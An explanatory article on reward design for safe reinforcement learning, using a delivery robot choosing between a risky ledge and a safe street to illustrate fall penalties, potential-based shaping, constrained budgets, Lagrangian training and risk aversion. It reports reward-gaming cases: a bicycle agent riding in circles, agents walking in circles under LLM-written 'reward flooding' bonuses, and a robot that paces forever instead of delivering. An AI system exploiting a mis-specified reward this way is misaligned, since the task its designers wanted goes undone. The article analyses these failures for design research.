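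A penalty of D on arrival in a dead end can make a state with some chance of reaching the goal worse than a dead end. Take a state whose only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which is more than D however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up in any state at a cost of D, so that no state costs more than D.

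Suppose the robot gets a penalty of 1 for each step and there is no discounting. Its total penalty is D if it gives up at once, 10 + 0.05D on average if it crosses the ledge, and 20 if it takes the street. The robot gives up at once if D is below about 10.5, crosses the ledge if D is between 10.5 and 200, and takes the street if D is above 200.

The third model is for failures too severe for any finite cost. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. If death has an infinite cost, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the planner can't compare them. The model therefore considers only the policies with the highest chance of reaching the goal, and picks the one with the lowest expected cost over the runs that succeed. For the robot, this again means taking the street, where its chance of arrival is 100% rather than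 95%.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a finite threshold for the penalty D, above which the second and third models have exactly the same best policies. As D grows, any policy that doesn't maximize the chance of arrival eventually scores worse in the second model than the third model's best policies. In the two-route example the threshold is 200, which is the ten steps saved divided by the 5% difference in the chance of arrival.

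Each problem has its own threshold. If the chance of a fall were 0.1%, the threshold would be 10,000. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D in advance, although they find it easy to guess in most cases. They tested the idea on 21 problems from planning competitions, and D = 500 gave the right policy in all of them. Solving a problem this way was at least ten times faster than solving the third model directly. For the robot, D = 500 would rule out a ledge with a 5% risk but not one with a 1% risk.

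A dead-end penalty below the threshold can produce ties between very different policies. In one of the paper's examples, the first action costs 1 and has a 50% chance of ending in a dead end, and the second costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner might return either one.

The second model is right for a designer who tolerates some risk, with a penalty of 10/q*, the undiscounted counterpart of the penalty formula. A designer who would never trade safety for speed can choose any penalty above the threshold, at least in a finite problem whose probabilities are known.

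### Why a potential cannot change the route

Instead of penalising the fall, a designer might add shaping rewards, such as a small bonus for walking on the street or keeping away from the edge. These have a poor record. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote a well-known case, a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in the 1990s. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

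In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of -1, a step in the right direction earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back earn 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

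F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for each move. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back down. In the bicycle example the step back now costs an extra 3, so going to and fro loses 2. The theorem says that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any other change to the reward may make a wrong policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

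The first part follows from adding up the shaping rewards over one run. For a run of three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a run of T moves, all the terms in the middle cancel in the same way, leaving

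γ^T · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, the total is −Φ(first state). The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping subtracts the same constant from the return of every policy and their order stays the same. (This sum counts the first move at full weight. The route values used here discount it by γ, which multiplies the constant by γ and changes nothing else.)

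Suppose the robot's designer gives every position on the street a potential of 50 and every other state a potential of 0. The first step onto the street then adds 49.5 to the reward, each of the next 18 steps subtracts 0.5, and the last step, from the street to the door, subtracts 50. After discounting, the first step contributes +49.0, the next 18 together contribute −8.1, and the last contributes −40.9, which add up to zero. The street is still worth 0.818 and the ledge 0.859. A potential of 5,000 would make all three amounts a hundred times larger, and they would still cancel. Giving the starting point a potential would shift the values of both routes by the same amount and leave the gap between them at 0.041.

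Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tried something close to this. Their agent saw only the squares around it and had to cross a small grid through the single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the run with a reward of 0. In one version, they used the straight-line distance to the goal as a potential and lowered the potential of every square next to the lava. This made no measurable difference to how well the agents learned. During the first 500,000 training steps, 56.3% of runs ended in the lava, compared with 53.3% when the potential had no lava term.

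The theorem is about the best policies, and an agent that hasn't finished learning may follow some other policy. Shaping can therefore affect which route the robot takes after a short training run. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that a potential based on the shortest path around the lava helped agents find the gap. Their success averaged 0.84 over all of training, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 without shaping. If the robot had not yet discovered the ledge, a potential might lead it to the street first, but more training would tend to undo this effect.

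### What happens where a run ends

The proof needs the potential to be 0 in every terminal state, including the one after a fall. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review of the theory, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits this condition to Grześ (2017) and notes that designers have to impose it explicitly when a program learns the potential.

Designers can easily break the condition by accident. Suppose the potential measures closeness to the door, with 1 at the door and 0.9 at the foot of the ledge beside it. If the designer forgets to set both to 0, the robot's last move earns an extra 0.99 if it arrives and 0.89 if it falls. The risk of falling that the robot will accept to save ten steps rises from 9.6% to 17.3%, because the robot gets credit for landing close to the door.

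A designer can also break the condition on purpose. A potential of −0.92 at the foot of the ledge and 0 everywhere else adds about −0.91 to the reward for a fall and nothing to the reward for any other move. This is the same as adding the fall penalty for a 5% tolerance.

When the other potentials are negative, as with minus the distance to the goal, setting the terminal potentials to 0 rewards the agent for entering any terminal state, even lava. The move raises the potential to 0, which earns an immediate bonus. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, with the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal gets about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most +0.12 for a step towards the goal. The agent gets no more shaping reward over the whole run by stepping into the lava, because the total is the same whether it ends there or at the goal. But early in training, the agent responds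 to the immediate bonus.

Early in training, agents died in 53.3% of runs with the straight-line potential, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 22.5% without shaping. When the agents could see a smaller area, the corresponding rates were 58.2%, 43.0% and 18.7%. In a simulator, these deaths waste only training time. If a physical robot learned on the ledge itself, they would matter far more than the guarantee about the final policy.

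### Shaping that does change the route

The theorem implies a shaping reward that changes the best route can't be potential-based. Such a reward changes the task, so the designer should judge it by whether it describes what the robot is meant to do. The fall penalty changes the task in this way, and it is useful because the designer cares about falls.

Other additions to the reward can make the long route worth more than the ledge without discouraging falls, as the designer wanted to do. Suppose the designer gives a single bonus of 0.05 for stepping onto the street. The long route is then worth 0.867, compared with 0.859 for the ledge. But the robot can get 0.892 by stepping onto the street for the bonus, then turning back and crossing the ledge. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted the bonus when the robot left the street.

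A small mistake in the formula can change the task. If the designer using the potential of 50 leaves out γ and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward, the robot gains 50 on its first step and loses 50 on its last, when discounting has made the loss smaller. The street then scores 8.6 more than the ledge, so the robot avoids the ledge. But the discounted loss keeps shrinking the longer the robot delays, so the best policy is to walk up and down the street forever and never deliver the parcel.

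Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how this kind of error affects training. They rewarded agents for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize them for moving away, as in the bicycle experiment. None of the 20 agents learned to reach the goal. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns about 2.0 after discounting, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

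### Choosing rewards by trial and error

Most designers set their rewards by trial and error rather than deriving them from a formula. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward this way. They change a number, train an agent, look at the result and try again.

To test how well the results carry over, the researchers returned to their food-and-water grid world. They defined each reward by four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and tested 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. They then ranked the rewards by how long the trained agents went without hunger. Changing the discount factor reshuffled the ranking almost completely. The correlation between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate,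 which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11.

One reward paid 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeated trials, its average score was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, but only between 5,000 and 20,000 with γ = 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had equally large effects. In a test of 107 rewards written by experts, one scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

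The 30 experts in the main study could have used the plain task reward, because every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of them added shaping. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

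Layout also mattered. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the correct policy optimal, but when they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. An expert who happened to test on an easy layout saw no sign that anything was wrong.

These results come from one small grid world with an exact measure of success, which many real tasks lack. Still, they suggest that watching training runs is an unreliable way to set a fall penalty. If the robot avoids the ledge, the penalty may be high enough, or the robot may not have learned to cross yet. If it crosses, the penalty may be too low, or the discount factor may have changed since the last run. A penalty that works on a ledge with a 5% risk has been tested only at that risk. The formula avoids these problems, but it requires an estimate of the time saved and a designer who can specify a tolerance.

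### Shaping rewards written by models

In several projects from 2026, a language model or a vision-language model (which also takes images as input) writes the shaping reward. Only some of these projects keep Ng and colleagues' guarantee.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, aim to shape rewards without changing the optimal policy. They give pairs of images from a robot's training to a small vision-language model and ask which image is closer to the goal, such as an open drawer. A second model learns a score from the answers. They use this score as the shaping potential, scaled to between 0 and 0.9 and set to 0 in terminal states.

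The model's answers were often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3% over seven tasks, where always picking the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. Training was still faster than with the sparse reward alone. In a door-opening test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer, and the agents started slowly but still learned the task. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which adds the learned score directly to the reward instead of using it as a potential, interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

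Bahrpeyma leaves open whether the guarantee covers this method. The potential changes during training, and the program updates the shaping rewards of stored past moves to match. If it updated the potential at only one end of each move, the terms in the sum would no longer cancel. If it updates both ends, the agent faces a series of slightly different problems, which the theorem about changing potentials doesn't cover. This seems fairly harmless for the choice of route, because every problem in the series has the same best policies as the original.

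In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model split a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They use the score as a potential and state that no error in the scores can change the best policies. They checked this by working through a three-state problem with four different potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the task reward, and the best policy was the same each time.

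However, the proof has a gap. The shaping reward uses the same subgoal at both ends of a move, so its terms cancel only while the subgoal stays the same. When the agent completes one subgoal and starts another, the difference between the two subgoals' scores in that state remains. The agent probably scores close to 1 on the subgoal it has just finished and much lower on the next, so this difference acts as a bonus for completing subgoals. The three-state check had no subgoals, so it could not reveal this. A bonus of 0.05 would reverse a difference of 0.041 between two routes, and the agent would be pushed towards the ledge if the plan split it into more subgoals than the street. Using the new subgoal's score at the end of the move would fix the proof.

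The check also shows why the potential in terminal states matters. In one of the four cases, Hounwanou and colleagues set the potential to 1 everywhere and report a value of 0.71 for the best policy. Subtracting the starting potential from the original value of 0.9 should give −0.1. The other 0.81 comes from the potential of 1 in the final state. This did no harm in their problem, which has only one way to finish, but it could for the delivery robot, which can finish at the door or at the foot of the ledge.

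A language model can probably supply the fact that falls break robots. If the designer turns that fact into a valid potential, it can change how the robot learns but not which route is best. To change the best route, the designer has to add the fact to the reward in a form that doesn't guarantee the best route stays the same. The model's mistakes can then change the best route too.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this unrestricted kind of reward. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward code for small grid worlds and trained ten agents per task. On a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 58.3% with the model's first attempt, and to 97.6% when the model could revise its code up to three times after short trial runs. On a task with a gap in a wall of lava, the first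 attempt lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revision raised it only to 54.4%.

One common fault, which the researchers call reward flooding, resembles the circling bicycle. In one case, the model wrote a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding in about 5% of runs.

To catch such faults, Wang and colleagues flag any reward that gives the agent a high return while its success rate is below 20%. Their feedback to the model also includes a list of common mistakes, which seems to account for much of the improvement. On one task, agents succeeded in 11.5% of runs when the feedback contained only the scores from the trial runs, and in 70.7% when it also contained the list.

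The flag would not catch a reward that sends the delivery robot across the ledge, because that robot succeeds in 95% of its runs.

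## Setting safety apart from the reward

A designer who sets a fall penalty has to decide how many deliveries a fall is worth. Some designers find it easier to choose a maximum fall rate, such as one fall in a hundred trips. They can leave the reward as it is and give the agent that rate as a separate limit.

### A budget for falls

The standard model of such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget d for the expected total cost of a run. In the notation of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent looks for the policy π that solves

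maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the policy's expected return and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of a fall, and d = 0.01 allows one fall in a hundred runs.

At γ = 0.99, the ledge has an expected return of 0.859 and a 5% chance of a fall, while the street has an expected return of 0.818 and no chance of a fall. A robot that takes the ledge in a fraction x of its runs, and the street in the rest, falls with probability 0.05x and has an expected return of 0.818 + 0.041x. If the chance of a fall is limited to 1%, x can be at most 0.2, so the best policy picks the ledge at random in 20% of runs, for an expected return of about 0.826. With a limit of 5% or more, the robot always takes the ledge, and with a limit of zero it always takes the street.

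Many papers, including *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discount the cost in the same way as the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall on step 10 counts as only 0.904 of a fall, so a budget of 1% allows a fall rate of 1.1%. For falls on step 100, the same budget allows 2.7%. A designer who wants to limit the actual probability of a fall should leave the cost undiscounted.

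Each kind of harm can have its own limit. The ten-step alley where the robot scrapes a parked bicycle is worth 0.904, so if the designer limited only falls, the robot would go that way on every run. If the designer also limits scrapes to 10% of runs, the best policy takes the alley in 10% of runs, the ledge in 20% and the street in 70%, for a value of 0.835.

A budget also stays the same however much the agent gains by taking the risk. If roadworks close the street, a robot with a 1% budget crosses the ledge on one day in five and stays at home on the others, even when it has urgent medicine to deliver. Raising the budget to 5% lets it set out every day, but it will keep using the ledge after the street reopens.

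### The coin toss

Few designers would expect a safety limit to make a robot choose its route at random. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, writes that it is often too hard to persuade people to accept randomisation, because they want to know who is accountable for a decision and why the system made it. If the robot fell from a ledge, the only explanation for why it was there would be a random number. Engineers could log the number and reproduce the choice, but that would not justify it.

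A budget of 1% is also different from a risk tolerance of 1%. A designer who would accept at most a 1% chance of a fall to save ten steps would reject the ledge on every trip. The constrained agent takes the ledge whenever it has budget left, because it gets no reward for leaving budget unused.

The right odds even depend on the robot's other trips. Suppose half of its deliveries start from a depot with no ledge nearby. Those trips use none of the budget, so on the other half the robot can cross the ledge 40% of the time instead of 20%. In a two-state example from Szepesvári, the best behaviour in one state similarly depends on how often the agent starts there. An operator who answers for a fleet's total accidents may be happy with this, but a person who lives below the ledge would not be.

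The agent at least doesn't have to randomise much. Szepesvári cites a textbook result by Eitan Altman that an agent with n budgets needs to randomise in at most n states. The delivery robot only has to toss its coin once, where the routes divide.

If the designer forbids the coin toss, the best policy under a 1% budget is to take the street every time, which lowers the value by only 0.008. In larger problems, ruling out randomness makes the search much harder. Szepesvári explains that a computer can find the best random policy by linear programming, a standard and efficient method, but that even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

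Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, applied a 5% failure limit to a simulated robot that had to steer past two obstacles with imperfect control. The optimal policy again made a random choice, this time between complete plans. In 100,000 runs, the robot collided about 3,000 times, and its average cost on successful runs was 16.1. Policies that minimised the chance of failure collided about ten times, but their average cost was 19.3 because they usually took a long detour. Otsubo calls these policies too conservative. Whether they are depends on the robot, since the faster plans caused about 300 times as many collisions.

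The robot stayed below the 5% limit because Otsubo's method uses an approximation that never understates the probability of failure. The limit counted every collision equally. When Otsubo raised the ongoing penalty for hitting the outer wall from 1 to 100, a policy that took the penalties from failed runs into account stopped hitting the wall.

All these budgets limit an average over runs. *Saute RL* (2022) aims instead for a limit that holds in every run, with probability one. For falls, this is the same as a budget of zero, because a run contains either one fall or none. The difference matters more for events that can happen many times in a run, such as steps close to an edge. If the designer allows three per run, an average limit would permit 30 in one run if the next nine had none, while a per-run limit would not. The robot has to keep track of how much of its allowance is left, so the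 method adds that number to the state.

### A price that adjusts itself

Most training methods turn the budget into a price. They introduce a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and work with the expression

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · [J_c(π) − d]

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ is set to the nonnegative value that minimizes L. If a policy is over budget, raising λ can make L arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is within budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the policy's return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within budget.

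In the two-route example, the best Lagrange multiplier is 0.041 ÷ 0.05, or about 0.825 per unit of fall probability, so raising the budget from 1% to 2% would add about 0.008 to the value of the best policy. This multiplier is the fall penalty of 0.91 that gave a 5% tolerance, discounted over ten steps. The designer of a constrained agent does not have to calculate it, because training finds it.

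For any fixed λ, the agent can train in the ordinary way on the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm then compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price. *CSPO* (2026) gives the usual rule:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · [J_c(π) − d])

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Researchers call this primal-dual training, where the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable.

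Suppose η is 1, the budget is 1%, and the robot fully learns the best route for the current price before each adjustment. The price starts at 0, so the robot takes the ledge and exceeds the budget by 4 percentage points, which raises the price by 0.04 each round. After 21 rounds the price reaches 0.84, and the robot switches to the street. It is now 1 percentage point under budget, so the price falls by 0.01 a round until it reaches 0.82, when the robot returns to the ledge. From then on, the robot alternates one round on the ledge with four on the street.

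The robot crosses the ledge exactly 20% of the time on average over this cycle, but each policy in the cycle either always crosses it or never does. An engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy therefore gets a robot that does one or the other. The budget also did not limit crossings in the first 21 rounds, when the robot crossed the ledge every time.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that primal-dual updates accumulate errors in the cost and can oscillate. One remedy, borrowed from the controllers in thermostats and motors, is to adjust the penalty weight based on the current excess cost and whether the cost is rising or falling, as well as the accumulated error.

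A budget of zero causes a different problem. The measured rate of falls can't be below zero, so the penalty per fall can rise but never come down. The usual guarantee that adjusting the penalty this way solves the original problem also assumes that some policy keeps the rate of falls strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

### Why the best price is not enough

An ordinary agent trained with the penalty fixed at its best value, 0.825, can still exceed the budget. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it won't the scalarization fallacy. At that penalty, the ledge is worth 0.859 − 0.041 = 0.818, the same as the street. Every mixture of the two is also worth 0.818, so the agent has no reason to choose the 20% mixture. It might learn to cross the ledge every time, which is five times what the budget allows.

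His general argument starts from the fact that an ordinary problem with a single reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. If the best fixed penalty were enough, one of these policies would also solve the constrained problem. But in some constrained problems, every non-random policy either violates the constraint or earns less reward than the best randomised policy that satisfies it.

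He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect the same result from any strategy, including always playing rock. Only an equal mixture protects her if Bob then changes his strategy. In the same way, the constrained agent needs the one mixture that leaves no reason to change the weight on the constraint.

The fallacy matters only when the best policy has to be random. With a budget of zero, any fixed penalty above 0.825 makes the robot take the street every time.

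*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that training on the penalized reward while updating λ converges to the optimal policy, because constrained problems have a zero duality gap. A zero gap means that the best λ gives the right value, as it does here, where 0.818 plus 0.825 times the 1% budget is 0.826. It doesn't guarantee that the latest policy is the right one, as the cycle between ledge and street shows.

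*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards can produce the best policy. Its solution is to make λ part of the state and keep updating it after training. A delivery robot built this way could follow the example's cycle of one trip on the ledge and then four on the street. It would meet the budget on average without choosing its route at random.

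Szepesvári proposes changing the policy gradually, so that it can settle on a mixture, and adjusting the penalty weight much faster. In a small simulation with two actions, this reached the right mixture, although it oscillated and was slow. When he adjusted the weight more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between the two actions. He wrote that nearly all the papers he knew of that used two speeds had adjusted the weight more slowly, and that he had not seen a complete analysis of adjusting it faster.

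### A test on driving

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared adjustable penalty weights with fixed ones on a driving benchmark. They used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that had first learned by imitating recorded driving. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes.

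| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed tuned weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Adjustable prices (the new method) | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Adjustable prices (PPO, an older method) | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

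These results are for scenes recorded on real roads. Reinforcement learning with fixed weights made the car faster but less safe, even though the tuned version put 80% of the weight on staying in the drivable area. With adjustable weights, the car made somewhat less progress but stayed on the road much more often. On harder, artificially generated scenes, the new method scored 0.516 and the older one 0.536, compared with 0.444 for imitation alone.

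Neither constrained car met all its limits. The car trained with the new method left the drivable area in 7% of scenes, although its budget was 1%. A budget is therefore a training target, and someone still has to measure whether the finished agent meets it.

The researchers also tried using the overall score as the reward. That score drops to zero after any serious violation, so it resembles a goal-only reward. The result was 0.612, worse than before training. They suggest that the all-or-nothing score removed the information the model needed to improve one kind of behaviour at a time.

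Girgis and colleagues' main technical finding concerns when to weight the components of the score. In GRPO, the method they started from, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's score is divided by the spread within the group. If the score already includes the weights, changing one weight changes the spread and therefore the effective weight of every other component. Girgis and colleagues instead scale each component separately, then apply the weights.

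They tested this in a grid where 20% of the tiles were lava and the agent received a reward only at the goal. It had a 1% budget for lava and another for a low battery. With the original calculation, training varied more between repetitions, and both rates soon dropped to nearly zero and stayed there. With the corrected calculation, the rates rose towards 1% as the agent used up its budgets. The researchers count this as a success because the agent did what the budgets specified. A designer who wanted as little contact with lava as possible would prefer the original calculation, but should have set a lower budget instead.

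### Can one reward put safety before speed?

These methods keep safety apart from the reward, but some researchers doubt that this is ever necessary. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Whether this holds for a preference for safety over speed depends on what it means for a reward to capture a goal.

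Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a demanding standard that requires the reward to rank all possible policies correctly, including the bad ones. They prove that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict priority, where speed only breaks ties between equally safe policies. It also rules out thresholds, where speed counts only once a policy is safe enough.

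Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants safety to have strict priority over speed and sets the penalty for a fall at 1,000 deliveries. Taking the street every time is still worth 0.818. Taking the street but wasting ten steps is worth 0.740, while crossing the ledge in one run in a thousand is worth 0.768. The occasional risk therefore scores higher than the wasted time, which is the reverse of their order under strict priority. Raising the penalty to a million deliveries gives the same result for a robot that crosses the ledge once in a million runs.

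A 1% threshold fails for another reason. The designer's ranking improves as the share of ledge crossings rises to 20%, then drops sharply. A weighted sum changes linearly with that share, so it cannot peak at 20%.

The difficulty disappears under a weaker standard, which requires only that the reward make the desired policy the best one. Skalse and Abate also show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is the best policy under some reward. The designer can give 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. A reward can therefore make the street the best route. A random policy can't be the only best one, so no reward singles out the 20% mixture.

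This construction has little practical use because the designer has to know the right action everywhere before writing the reward. A large penalty for falling is more useful. In the finite, fully known problems that Kolobov and colleagues studied, a high enough penalty gives the same best policies as strictly prioritizing safety over speed.

Skalse and Abate prefer the demanding standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. That is a good reason to check how a reward compares imperfect policies, but a weaker one to insist on strict priority, which few designers would want once they saw its consequences. Crossing the ledge once in a thousand runs adds a 1-in-20,000 chance of a fall, and many people would accept that risk to keep the robot from wasting ten steps on every trip.

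*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways a designer might describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of individual runs. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given environment or report that none exists.

Some of these failures come from a lack of memory. Suppose the robot passes two bollards, and pedestrians can predict its path as long as it passes both on the same side. Left-left and right-right are both acceptable. But if the state at the second bollard doesn't record which side the robot took at the first, any reward that makes both of these policies best also makes left-right best. Adding that record to the state solves the problem.

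Instructions about what the robot could do are harder to turn into a reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of never entering a state from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one. This rule would help if a simulator underestimated the danger of the ledge. For one known town, the designer could list and penalise all the places to avoid, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses the rule in every environment.

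### When a single reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show that a reward can represent a designer's preferences exactly when they meet five conditions. The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory. The designer must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness), and the comparisons must not go in circles (transitivity). Mixing two prospects with the same third one must not reverse their order (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). The fifth condition is that putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step.

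A reward that depends on the latest step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold.

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that constraints can violate independence and continuity, and the delivery robot's constraint violates them too. With a 1% budget, always taking the street is better than always taking the ledge, because the ledge is over budget. The preference reverses when each option is mixed with the street, so that the original option applies to only one run in five. The first mixture still takes the street every time, while the second takes the ledge in 20% of runs, which is within budget and worth more.

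Continuity fails at the edge of the budget. The 20% mixture is better than always taking the street, which is better than always taking the ledge. But adding even a tiny share of ledge trips to the 20% mixture puts it over budget and makes it worse than always taking the street. So no gamble between the 20% mixture and always taking the ledge is exactly as good as always taking the street.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. One could equally conclude that a budget is a strange preference. If the ledge is too dangerous for today's parcel, it is hard to see why four safe trips should make it acceptable. For a designer who can say how much a fall matters compared with a delivery, a penalty seems the better choice. A budget is more useful to someone who can't make that comparison, and so doesn't satisfy the completeness condition, or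 who has to meet a rate that a regulator has set. It is also useful when a program has to learn the limit from people.

### Disliking uncertain returns

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change what the agent maximises. An ordinary agent maximises its average return, so it prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. One common measure is the entropic risk of the return G:

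−(1/β) · log E[e^(−βG)]

where E means the average over runs. The larger β is, the more the agent dislikes uncertainty, and as β approaches 0 the formula approaches the ordinary average.

The street gives the delivery robot a guaranteed 0.818, so the street scores 0.818 at every β. The ledge gives 0.904 with 95% probability and 0 otherwise. It scores 0.848 at β = 0.5 and 0.815 at β = 1.5, so the robot switches to the street at about β = 1.42, without any penalty for falls. However, the choice now depends on the scale of the reward. Raising the reward for a delivery from 1 to 10 has the same effect on the choice as multiplying β by ten.

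In this example, raising the discount factor above 0.9949 also sends the robot down the street, but patience and caution are different preferences. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) vary them separately in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, using an 8 × 8 grid where the agent can move only up or right. Six cells on the diagonal end the run, and each offers either a fixed reward or one of two equally likely amounts. They calculate the best cell for three levels of risk aversion and two kinds of discounting, including the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kT).

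| Risk aversion | Exponential discounting, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| β = 0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| β = 1.5 | a certain 20, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

All six combinations lead to different choices. Switching to hyperbolic discounting moves the risk-neutral agent to a nearer cell but both risk-averse agents to a farther one, because this formula penalises early delays more heavily and later ones less. The grid's payoffs were arranged to separate the two preferences, so the example doesn't indicate how often they would conflict in practice, but it does show that adjusting γ is an unreliable way to make an agent cautious.

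A designer generally can't build risk aversion into the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two rewards that rank every conceivable run in the same order can differ only in scale and by a constant. The usual risk-averse formulas transform the return nonlinearly, so no reward reproduces them. Tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, are an exception. There the designer can freely choose the return for each ending, but this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward may not suit another one.

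The underlying difficulty is again that the agent must remember past rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first reward. Moghimi and colleagues therefore add the reward collected so far to the state and let the policy change with time.

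This kind of risk aversion protects the robot only from outcomes that lower its return. The alley with the parked bicycle gives a guaranteed return of 0.904, so it remains the best route at every value of β.

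## Using human judgements of the agent's behaviour

Penalties, budgets and risk measures all require a number from the designer. Someone who would stop the robot at the foot of the ledge may not know how many deliveries a fall is worth. They can still say "no" when the robot steps onto the ledge, or watch two recorded trips and pick the better one. People can also object to harms nobody thought to list, such as the scraped bicycle.

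An algorithm then has to turn these judgements into behaviour. In some algorithms a few objections permanently override the reward, while in others the reward eventually outweighs them.

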